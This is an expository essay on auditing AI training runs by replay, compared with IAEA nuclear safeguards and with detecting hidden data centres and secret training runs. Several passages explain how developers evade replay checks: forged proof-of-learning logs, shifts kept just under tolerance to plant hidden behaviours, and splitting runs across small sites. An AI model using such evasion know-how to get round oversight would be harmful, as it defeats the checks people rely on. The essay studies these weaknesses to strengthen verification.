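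On a single type of chip, most operations repeat exactly. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes a tool for checking kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. The paper found that only one of 100 kernels in a benchmark added numbers in an order that could change from run to run. Exact repetition is harder across different types of chip. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained two networks on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on, because each step started from the slightly different weights produced by the step before.

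### Setting the tolerance

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues express the error of a replay as a share of the distance that the segment moved the weights:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the declared weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the declared weights at the end, and ŵ is the weights the auditor gets from the replay. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. A perfect match gives e = 0. A developer that skipped the segment and declared the starting weights as the end weights would get e = 1.

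To set the tolerance δ, the auditor trains a model with the declared recipe and replays segments of that run. The tolerance is ten times the largest error among these honest replays, with a minimum of 0.0001.

*OVIG* compares gradients instead. The auditor calculates the gradient, the change in the weights indicated by the next batch of data, once from the declared end weights and once from the replayed ones. The auditor then checks the differences between the two gradients at many percentiles, from smallest to largest, so that averaging doesn't hide a big change to a few weights. The limits on these differences came from honest replays on ten types of GPU, nine made by Nvidia and one by AMD. With limits set on the first 100 steps of a run, the test rejected at most 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. For actual audits, *OVIG* triples the limits.

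Both parties must agree on the measure and the limit in advance, or either could argue for a more convenient one after seeing the result. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which deals with chains of AI tasks that never repeat exactly, fixes both at commitment.

### Proof-of-learning and the forged logs

Replay with a tolerance has a poor record. Replay audits build on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues. The verifier replays training intervals, starting with those in which the weights changed most, and accepts the developer's log if the results are close enough to the declared weights.

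Within two years, Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2023) had constructed logs that passed this check and took less computation to make than honest training, as Nguyen and colleagues recount. Fang and colleagues' paper is titled *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*. Srivastava and colleagues blame the tolerance. Honest replays don't match exactly, so the verifier must accept anything within a certain distance, and a forger only has to get within that distance.

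In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed an alternative that exploits a model's tendency to memorise the data it has just seen. Srivastava and colleagues write that it resists several of the known forgeries but depends on memorisation that may not always happen. In a later comparison, a developer that secretly steered training towards wrong answers could pass *OVIG*'s version of this check and still change 86 percent of the borderline predictions it targeted, as many as it could change with no check at all.

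### Ten replays of 1,620 training runs

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small network: a classifier for particle physics data, a convolutional network that distinguished cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that compressed and restored images of handwritten digits. They built each in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

The main experiment had 1,620 runs, of which 405 were honest. In the others, the developer cheated by reversing the sign of some gradient entries at every step, corrupting part of the training data, or stopping early and making up the rest of the run. Each kind of cheating affected 10, 30 or 50 percent of the entries, data or steps.

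The auditor replayed ten 50-step segments from each run. The auditor also used a statistical check to compare figures the developer had reported for every step, such as the size of the gradient, with figures from the auditor's own run. The table shows the combined outcome of the two checks next to the share of fabricated runs that should escape detection according to the earlier formula, which is (1−s)^10 for ten replays and a fabricated share s.

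| Network | Honest runs rejected | Accepted with 10 percent fabricated | Accepted with 30 percent fabricated | Accepted with 50 percent fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 0 | 38 percent | 2 percent | 0 |
| Cats and dogs | 4.4 percent | 47 percent | 4 percent | 0 |
| Autoencoder | 0 | 31 percent | 2 percent | 0 |
| Formula | | 35 percent | 3 percent | 0.1 percent |

The auditor caught every run with reversed signs or corrupted data. That kind of cheating alters every step, so any segment the auditor draws will fail. The auditor missed the fabricated runs about as often as the formula predicts, except for the unlucky draws for the cats-and-dogs network described earlier.

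One run escaped detection for a different reason. The auditor drew the segment in which the developer had stopped training, after 35 of its 50 steps. The segment's error was 0.58, below the δ of 0.65 for that network, so it passed.

The measured error of 0.58, for a segment that was 70 percent genuine, is close to what random steps would produce. Training moves the weights back and forth, and if each step went in a random direction, the distance covered would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. Leaving out the last 15 of 50 steps would then give an error of √(15/50), or about 0.55.

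For the cats-and-dogs network, δ ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the GPU did not repeat that network's convolutions exactly. By the same square-root estimate, if δ were 0.84, a developer could skip 35 of the 50 steps in every segment and still pass, saving 70 percent of the computing. Drawing more segments would not expose the skipped steps. The tolerance therefore determines the γ of a replay.

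### Made-up statistics that look honest

The statistical check added little to replay. Its most useful figure was the share of the gradient that points in a consistent direction. Reversing the sign of a share s of the gradient's entries reduces this figure to (1−2s)² of its honest value, so reversing 30 percent of them leaves 16 percent. The check reliably caught reversals of 30 percent or more of the entries, but replay caught those as well.

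Nguyen and colleagues found that three statistical detectors could not detect fabricated runs. The forger filled the gap with its own genuine statistics from an earlier part of the run and added a little noise. Given pairs of runs, one fabricated and one honest, the detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The scores for fabricated and honest runs were so close that no threshold would have separated them. One of the detectors did pick out runs with corrupted data 98 percent of the time for the particle-physics network and every time for the autoencoder.

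Checking one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training it again, mostly because the statistical check required the auditor to train a complete run for comparison. For the particle-physics network with 300,000 weights, training took 25 seconds and verification took 52, but the ten replays took only 0.4 seconds. An auditor of a large model could drop the statistical check and set δ from a few honest segments, which is roughly how *OVIG* sets its limits.

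The networks tested were at least a million times smaller than a model with half a trillion weights. Nguyen and colleagues used only one dataset for each kind of network and repeated each setting with three random seeds. More importantly, their forger did not try to get past the replay. It declared the same checkpoint repeatedly, which gives an error of 1, while δ never exceeded 0.84. They did not test the kind of forged log that had defeated proof-of-learning, so SciCheck shows that random draws find crude fakes at the expected rate but provides little evidence about skilled ones.

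### How false alarms add up

About 3 percent of the honest cats-and-dogs runs failed the replay check. Spread over ten replays, this is a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 percent per replay. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest developer fails at least one of n replays is 1 − 0.997^n. That chance is 8 percent with 29 replays and 59 percent with 296, the number needed to detect that 1 percent of a run is fabricated.

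The table shows how quickly the risk rises, using measured rates from both studies. The last row gives the rate an auditor would need to keep the risk at 1 percent over 296 replays.

| False-alarm rate per replay | At least one in 29 replays | At least one in 296 replays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 percent (*OVIG*, limits taken from a different dataset) | 27 percent | 96 percent |
| 0.43 percent (*OVIG*, highest rate before tripling the limits) | 12 percent | 72 percent |
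| 0.3 percent (SciCheck, cats and dogs) | 8 percent | 59 percent |
| 0.0034 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |

The first two rows are *OVIG*'s worst cases. When it reused tripled limits in new settings, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.055 percent, which still gives a 15 percent chance of at least one false alarm over 296 replays. Under *OVIG*'s rules, a developer forfeits its payment and part of its deposit if a single segment fails. The deposit calculation assumes that this happens to an honest developer in 0.5 percent of audits, which is optimistic for a large sample unless the false-alarm rate is far below that average.

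The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the honest training runs of the middle-sized networks with the same seeds and changed only the auditor's comparison run. Three honest cats-and-dogs runs of that size had failed the replay check in the main experiment, but none failed with either of two new comparison runs. The original δ was probably too small because the auditor's own run happened to show unusually little error. A δ that is too small affects every replay in an audit, so some honest developers would face several false alarms and others none, and the average risk of at least one would be below 59 percent.

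Small calibration samples make this worse. An honest replay failed only if its error was more than ten times the largest error the auditor had seen during calibration. Even that margin may be too small, because the largest of a few errors does not reliably predict the largest of thousands.

### Replaying a failed segment again

An auditor can reduce false alarms by replaying each failed segment and counting it as a defect only if it fails again. This is better than widening δ until false alarms are rare, which would let through more partly fabricated segments. If errors in the two replays are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent per replay becomes 0.0009 percent per segment, and the risk of any false alarm over 296 segments drops from 59 percent to 0.3 percent. An honest audit needs less than one extra replay on average.

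The second replay helps a developer whose error is near the tolerance, since a partly fabricated segment that fails half the time would fail twice in a row only a quarter of the time. It hardly helps a developer that skipped a whole segment, because the error stays close to 1 however many times the auditor replays the segment.

Two replays on the same chip with deterministic software give the same result, so the auditor learns nothing from the second. The auditor should change something, ideally by switching to the type of chip the developer used. Even then, a second replay changes only the auditor's share of the error. The developer's share is already in the declared weights, and if unusual rounding in the developer's run caused the failure, the segment may fail every time. IAEA inspectors face the same limit when they reweigh a drum, because reweighing corrects their own mistake but not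 one in the operator's records.

*OVIG* uses a committee with an odd number of members, who each replay the selected segments, and a majority must accept. If five members vote on each segment separately, and each independently has a 0.3 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a segment, the chance that three of them wrongly reject the same one is about one in 3.7 million. If each member instead voted to reject the whole audit after any failure among 296 segments, a majority would reject an honest developer 66 percent of the time. A committee of five also requires five times as much replaying, whereas repeating only the failed segments adds almost none.

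### Errors that start afresh and shifts that add up

In a nuclear plant, one badly calibrated scale can add the same error to every drum. Replay errors are less of a problem because they don't carry over between segments. Each replay starts from the checkpoint that the developer declared, which already includes any rounding differences from earlier segments. An auditor who replays 296 segments therefore measures only the drift within each one, whereas the differences would grow from beginning to end if the auditor repeated the whole run.

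Honest error can still change during a run. In *OVIG*'s tests it was largest early in training and then shrank, so limits set on the first steps rarely led to false accusations later. But those limits also left the most room for tampering near the end, when a developer would want to plant a backdoor. Resetting the limits several times during a run would reduce that room.

The fresh start also helps a developer that shifts the weights by slightly less than the tolerance in every segment, the counterpart of a bias defect in nuclear safeguards. Each replay measures at most one of these shifts, but they all accumulate in the model.

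Suppose δ is 0.05 and a run has 10,000 segments. If a developer shifts the weights in the same direction in every segment, by 5 percent of that segment's own movement, the shifts add up to 500 times the movement of one segment. Honest training would move the weights only 100 times the movement of one segment if each segment moved them in a random direction. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because training counteracts a shift that makes the model worse at its task, but it may not counteract a shift that adds a hidden behaviour the training data never exercise.

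*OVIG* tested a developer that knew the limits and steered each update as far towards chosen wrong answers as the limits allowed. The target was a language model with 4 billion weights. Over 100 steps, unlimited steering changed 86 percent of the chosen predictions. Steering within the gradient limits changed none, and its average effect was about 180,000 times smaller. When the auditor instead compared weights by distance, as in proof-of-learning, steering changed no predictions with one-step segments, 31 percent with 400-step segments and all of them with 2,000-step segments.

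The choice of measure evidently matters a lot, and checking more segments would not have made up for a bad measure. But the test covered only 100 steps, which is few compared with a large run, so it does not show how far tiny shifts could add up over many thousands of steps.

An auditor could look for such shifts with something like the difference statistic D, adding up the differences, weight by weight, over all the replays instead of judging each replay separately. If honest rounding errors point in random directions, their sum over 296 replays is only about 17 times as large as a single error, while a shift that always points the same way becomes 296 times as large. As with D, a systematic error would weaken the test, because honest differences would also add up if the auditor's chips consistently rounded differently from the developer's.

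### Recording the rounding

The parties to a training audit can eliminate the difference between two computers, which inspectors can't do with the error of a scale. Srivastava and colleagues did this in 2024 by recording how the developer's chips rounded. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the result after every layer of the network. This usually removes the small differences between chips, except when a number lies almost exactly halfway between two possible results and one chip rounds up while the other rounds down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded numbers close to halfway, and the auditor copies that direction where the two would otherwise disagree.

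This gave identical weights on all three types of GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged directions per training step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones, so the developer had to log 18 to 105 megabytes per step, depending on the model and the compression. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. *OVIG* calculates that such logs would need more than a thousand times as much storage as its own method with 2,000-step segments.

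The log also gives the developer some influence over the result, because the auditor follows it. A developer that knew which chip the auditor would use could try different directions for the doubtful roundings and choose the resulting model it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves little scope for harm, since the developer would still have to use the declared data and settings, but they call for more research. A tolerance gives the developer much more freedom, because it lets the developer adjust every weight.

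### Training that repeats exactly

The alternative is to make the chips calculate in a fixed order from the start. Xia and colleagues trained language models with 7 to 14 billion weights this way and replayed 2,100 steps, all of which matched to the last bit. The models' accuracy at predicting text was within about a hundredth of a percentage point of that of models trained with ordinary software.

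Training the 7-billion-weight model took 13 to 50 percent longer, with the largest increase for the longest texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from fixing the order of calculation. The auditor needs the same software and type of chip as the developer, and the experiments covered only fine-tuning with a small set of added weights. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) replays parts of a language model's answers instead of its training, and also requires identical hardware and software.

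Donaghy and colleagues removed the need for matching hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip and always rounds after multiplying and again after adding. It treats the tiniest numbers as zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do, and it calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. It also puts the training data in an order that doesn't depend on the number of machines, so one computer can repeat a training step that a cluster ran. These changes caused the fivefold slowdown mentioned earlier.

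With exact replay, δ is zero. A developer can't hide small shifts, and a segment with 35 genuine steps out of 50 fails. Rounding no longer causes false alarms, whether the auditor checks 29 segments or 296. But making replay exact slows every step of the run. In the earlier example, 296 replays repeat 3 percent of the run, so a slowdown of 13 to 50 percent would add several times as much computing time as the audit. Developers might resist that unless they wanted reproducible software for their own reasons.

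Badash and colleagues give the extra work to the auditor, so the developer can keep its fast software. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add inside a matrix multiplication, and wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor. The program exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU the developer used. But an ordinary processor is far slower at this work, and a complete replay must also reproduce every other operation and the way the chips combine their results.

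Such a program may be most useful for settling disputes. If an exact replay fails, the developer and the auditor can compare fingerprints from the middle of the segment, then from the middle of the half where the fingerprints diverged, and so on until they reach the first step that differs. Srivastava and colleagues use this kind of search to let a judge with little computing power decide who is right. If the search continued down to a single matrix multiplication, the judge could recompute it without a GPU.

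The result would show which side's number was wrong, but not why. If a chip miscalculated once during an honest run, the mismatch would remain however many times the segment was replayed, and the auditor would still have to investigate it before accusing anyone.

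## Undeclared facilities and undeclared training runs

An auditor who replays training runs learns only about the runs the developer declared, even when every replay matches exactly. Nuclear inspectors who sample an operator's list have the same problem. If the operator keeps every listed drum full and makes plutonium in an unlisted building, the number of defects in the sampling formula is zero, so the inspectors will find no defects however many drums they open.

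The IAEA therefore needs other methods for the last of its three safeguards aims, detecting undeclared material and activities anywhere in a state. It developed most of these methods after two discoveries in the early 1990s.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in Iraq. Within months, inspectors found a large secret programme that enriched uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned. Part of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in undeclared buildings. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop inspectors photographing a convoy of trucks that was carrying the magnets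 away.

The earlier inspectors had made no statistical mistake. Nobody had taken the fuel they were checking, so a larger sample would have given the same result. The standard agreement let the agency request a special inspection elsewhere, but the agency had never used this power to visit an undeclared site.

### North Korea, 1992

In North Korea, measurements at a declared plant contradicted the declaration. In 1992 the government reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors could measure the 90 grams and find the amount correct. They also sampled the plant's equipment and waste, which let them work out when the plutonium had been separated.

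The method relies on radioactive decay. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and chemical separation removes the americium that has built up, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the separation took place. After one year, 4.7 percent of the plutonium-241 has become americium, rising to 9.2 percent after two years and 13.5 percent after three. A single campaign should have left plutonium of a single age, but the samples pointed to at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the plutonium also did not match the mix in the waste that was supposed to come from the same fuel.

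This showed that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA started a review, named Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to finish in two years. The agency could carry out some of the resulting measures under its existing agreements, such as taking dust samples in places inspectors already visited. Others needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model text for granting it, the Additional Protocol. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol's aim as providing assurance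 about both declared and possible undeclared activities by widening the agency's access to information and sites.

Besides its stocks of material, a state with a protocol in force must report its nuclear research, its uranium mines, and its production and trade of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. Under the protocol, the agency must not check the additional information mechanically or systematically. Inspectors choose these visits to answer specific questions rather than at random.

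At the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, bringing the total to 146. Iran is not among them. It applied the protocol's terms voluntarily until February 2021, as the IAEA (2025) reported to its board.

### Dust as evidence

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes surfaces with small squares of clean cotton cloth and seals them in bags. A laboratory searches the dust for uranium and plutonium and can measure the isotopes in single particles. A particle of uranium dioxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms. Plants that process uranium can't keep all such particles off their walls and equipment. If a state says it has never enriched beyond 5 percent, even one particle at 60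 percent needs an explanation.

Apparent evidence of undeclared activity may have an innocent explanation, or at least one other than the obvious. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment in Iran. The agency later concluded that most of the particles had probably arrived on second-hand parts from abroad.

Particles can also outlast the activity that produced them by many years. In 2019 the IAEA's evaluations raised new questions about undeclared material in Iran, and samples from undeclared places contained uranium particles. By May 2025 the agency had concluded that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, according to a summary by NonPro Archive (2025). Iran gave no technically credible explanation and had cleaned up sites before the agency could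 examine them. Inspectors can tell from particles that uranium was once in a building, but not how much there was or where it is now.

### A conclusion without a probability

Since the 1990s the IAEA has evaluated each state as a whole. Analysts look for contradictions between the state's declarations and inspection results, dust samples, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. Under the state-level concept, they consider possible routes to a weapon, including those that use hidden plants.

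The best result a state can receive is the IAEA's broader conclusion, which states that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. The agency draws it when it finds no diversion of declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. For a state without an additional protocol, the agency concludes at most that declared material remained in peaceful use. The United Arab Emirates has received the broader conclusion four years in a row, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, so the agency can streamline its routine inspections there.

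In its report for 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. It could not draw that conclusion for Ukraine, where the war prevented inspectors from checking some declared material, although they found nothing that suggested a weapons programme. The agency could not draw even the narrower conclusion about declared material for several Iranian facilities, where it has lost continuity of knowledge.

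A broader conclusion comes with no detection probability. Inspectors can calculate one for a sample of drums because they draw the sample at random from a complete list, but no list includes the hidden plants. Inspectors could draw from all the buildings in a country, but checking 500 buildings at random out of 100,000 would give them a 0.5 percent chance of entering the right one. They do much better by following clues. But whether a clue exists depends on how careful the state has been, which nobody can calculate from the sample size.

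Finding no indications of a hidden plant is evidence that there isn't one, and a more thorough search makes that evidence stronger. Suppose analysts initially think there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a hidden plant. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 3.2 percent if their methods would reveal such a plant 70 percent of the time, but only to 8.2 percent if they would reveal it 20 percent of the time. Both the initial chance and the detection rate are judgements, and the few known cases of hidden plants are too different from one another to provide a reliable estimate of either.

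### Secret runs on known chips

A developer can train a secret model on chips the auditor knows about, or on chips in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. A sampling calculation like the one for drums is possible only in the first case, because the auditor has a list of chips to sample from.

A balance of computing capacity is too imprecise to expose a modest secret run, so Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on each chip to log fingerprints of the weights in its memory. The chip would have to do this at random moments, because a developer who could predict the timing could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The developer would have to produce, for every fingerprint, the transcript of a training run that led to those weights. Inspectors would select chips at random, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for signs of tampering.

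The chance h that one inspected chip exposes a secret run is the run's share of the developer's chip time, multiplied by the chance that the chip logged a snapshot:

h = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. The chip logs an average of f snapshots a day, and T_m is the number of days in a monitoring period. After k inspections, the chance of having found the run is 1−(1−h)^k, the same formula as for replayed segments.

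In Shavit's example, a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips, each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, and the monitoring period is 30 days. A chip used for the run then has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one snapshot in that period. The table applies the formula to two of his run sizes, each spread over a year.

| | Run the size of GPT-3 | Run about 400 times as large |
|---|---|---|
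| Operations | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| Chips needed for a year | 10 | 4,030 |
| Share of the developer's chips | 0.01 percent | 4 percent |
| Chance that one inspection exposes the run | 0.0095 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Inspections for a 90 percent chance | about 24,300 | 60 |

These figures assume that the chips always work at full speed. At 40 percent utilisation, the same run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and inspectors would need only about 9,700 inspections for the smaller run and 24 for the larger. The developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since inspectors get more opportunities to draw each one. Logging more often than every ten days would not help inspectors much, because 95 percent is already close to the maximum. But if chips logged a snapshot only every 100 days, the number of inspections needed would nearly quadruple.

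The calculation leaves out some ways to cheat. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, so Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, unless inspectors set a lower limit. Several developers could each contribute a few chips to one run, which inspectors could counter only by sampling all the developers together. A government could also persuade the chipmaker to build in a way to turn off the log.

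Exempting chips from monitoring may be a bigger weakness. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from training. He expected some chips would have to go unmonitored until someone found a way to do this. If the developer in the example could exempt a tenth of its chips, those 10,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation.

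### What has become of the proposal

Later plans treat chip logs as one measure among several. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four include checks built into the chips, three include re-running declared work, and seven include a register of chip locations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have proposed ways to monitor known chips but have not finalised them.

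Koopmanschap and Barten are nevertheless optimistic about this part of the problem. They assume that an agreement would put all AI chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could combine chip logs and replays with cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could have those chips' power cut and check that it stayed off. This requires no breakthrough in cryptography or chip design, but a developer would have to accept that its data centre might be shut down over an unresolved question. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether their measures are technically feasible, not whether states or companies would agree to them.

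Old chips are another difficulty. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that might never support secure logging. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest monitoring such chips from outside, through their power use and connections, but say it is an open question whether this would always work.

The number of chips has also grown. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors was based on ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million, which would require about 470 inspectors at the speed Shavit assumed. One of the agreements they review would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the size Shavit considered, and enforcing that limit by chip sampling alone would take about 4,600 inspectors. Chip sampling remains practical for the largest runs but would be a very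 large undertaking at a lower limit.

### Data centres that nobody declared

These inspections cover only chips on the register. To find hidden data centres, inspectors have to look for physical traces, or for people and documents that reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this search the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous capabilities require less computing, because smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings.

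Cooling equipment is the best clue to a data centre in overhead images, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The table gives their description of how this clue weakens as data centres get smaller, and how long each size would need to perform 10^25 operations, assuming 40 percent utilisation.

| Size in H100 chips or the equivalent | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10^25 operations |
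|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building this small | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The 10,000-chip facility would fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so cooling towers beside such a small building stand out. An image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test set but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical limit of satellite detection at roughly 10,000 chips, but they caution that this estimate rests on a single study, Clymer's. Intelligence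 agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A state that wants to hide a data centre would disguise its cooling or build it underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground structures. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

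### Power, people and inspections

Electricity records can reveal a data centre because it draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and count 137 known cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, which a government running a secret programme could prevent. The government might also power the data centre off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on that scale.

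The power needed is falling too. According to the same paper, the amount of computing chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in five years a cluster that draws about 1 MW could match the computing performance of one that draws 10 MW today.

People may be a better source of information than satellites. Engineers, builders and suppliers know what they are working on, and inspectors could interview them or offer whistleblowers protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers such human intelligence highly feasible and possible to set up in less than a year. It works best against large projects. If each of 200 people who knew about a site had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A determined state would choose loyal staff and watch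 them, so its chances of being reported would probably be lower than these figures.

Baker and colleagues propose combining satellite images with inspections of suspicious sites. They also borrow an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. At a declared data centre, this could reveal a hidden room full of chips. They concede that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect with any of these methods.

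### Under the sea

One suggested hiding place is the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a leading model there with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Microsoft ran a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed. But the capsule used only 240 kilowatts, while the cluster in the study would need 150 to 200 megawatts, or at least 600 such capsules.

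Existing undersea cables could deliver the power, and seawater would cool the chips. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Technicians can replace a faulty connection within hours on land, but with current undersea designs they would have to raise the whole capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

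The sea would disperse the heat from such a cluster while it was running, so satellites would probably detect the heat only in calm, shallow water. Construction would be easier to notice. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables, and these ships broadcast their positions because they are commercial vessels. Teague and colleagues think an underground or disguised site on land is more likely.

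### Splitting a secret run

A state could also divide a secret run among many small sites. Ordinary training needs extremely fast connections because all the chips exchange their results at every step. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one copy of the changes is 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 27 minutes. An exchange that long is far too slow to repeat at every step, but acceptable if the sites exchange changes only a few times a day.

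Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could perform 10^25 operations in about a month, if splitting the work did not reduce efficiency. Each site's cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's from outside. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the growing success of decentralised training was already a challenge for methods that search for large clusters.

As shown earlier, an operator gains nothing by dividing a theft among several strata, because the risk of detection depends only on the total amount taken. With hidden data centres, the risk depends on the size of each site. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding one site with 10,000 chips. To have the same chance of finding at least one of ten sites with 1,000 chips, they would need a 21 percent chance of finding each one. The satellite classifier detected none of the smaller sites it was tested on. Splitting the run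 therefore helps the state avoid detection by satellite, but it may not help against informants, since ten sites need more staff, suppliers and network connections, and finding one could lead inspectors to the other nine.

### What each activity leaves behind

Enriched uranium does not occur in nature, so a particle of it is specific evidence that someone enriched uranium, at that site or elsewhere. Heat from a data centre shows only that machines are running, because a forbidden training run gives off the same heat as a permitted one. The heat stops when the power is switched off, and the chips look the same afterwards. If inspectors arrived fifteen years late, as the IAEA did at the Iranian sites, swipe samples from every surface in an old data centre would not show what had been trained there.

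Chip purchases leave a more durable record, which gives AI inspectors an advantage over nuclear ones. Uranium is mined in many countries, and a state can build its own centrifuges. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced processors, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and that only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave a few factories and register each buyer. Shavit proposed such a directory in 2023, with inspectors confirming during their random checks that each chip was still with its registered owner.

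Records of chips already sold are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 percent of the total.

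### How large a secret could remain

The optimistic view depends on these factories. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the day it took effect, a cheat would have only the chips it had already hidden. Inspectors would need to search for that existing stock once, rather than guard against new ones forever, and the hidden chips would fall further behind the best ones each year. Koopmanschap and Barten think current technology is good enough for this tracking because nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today.

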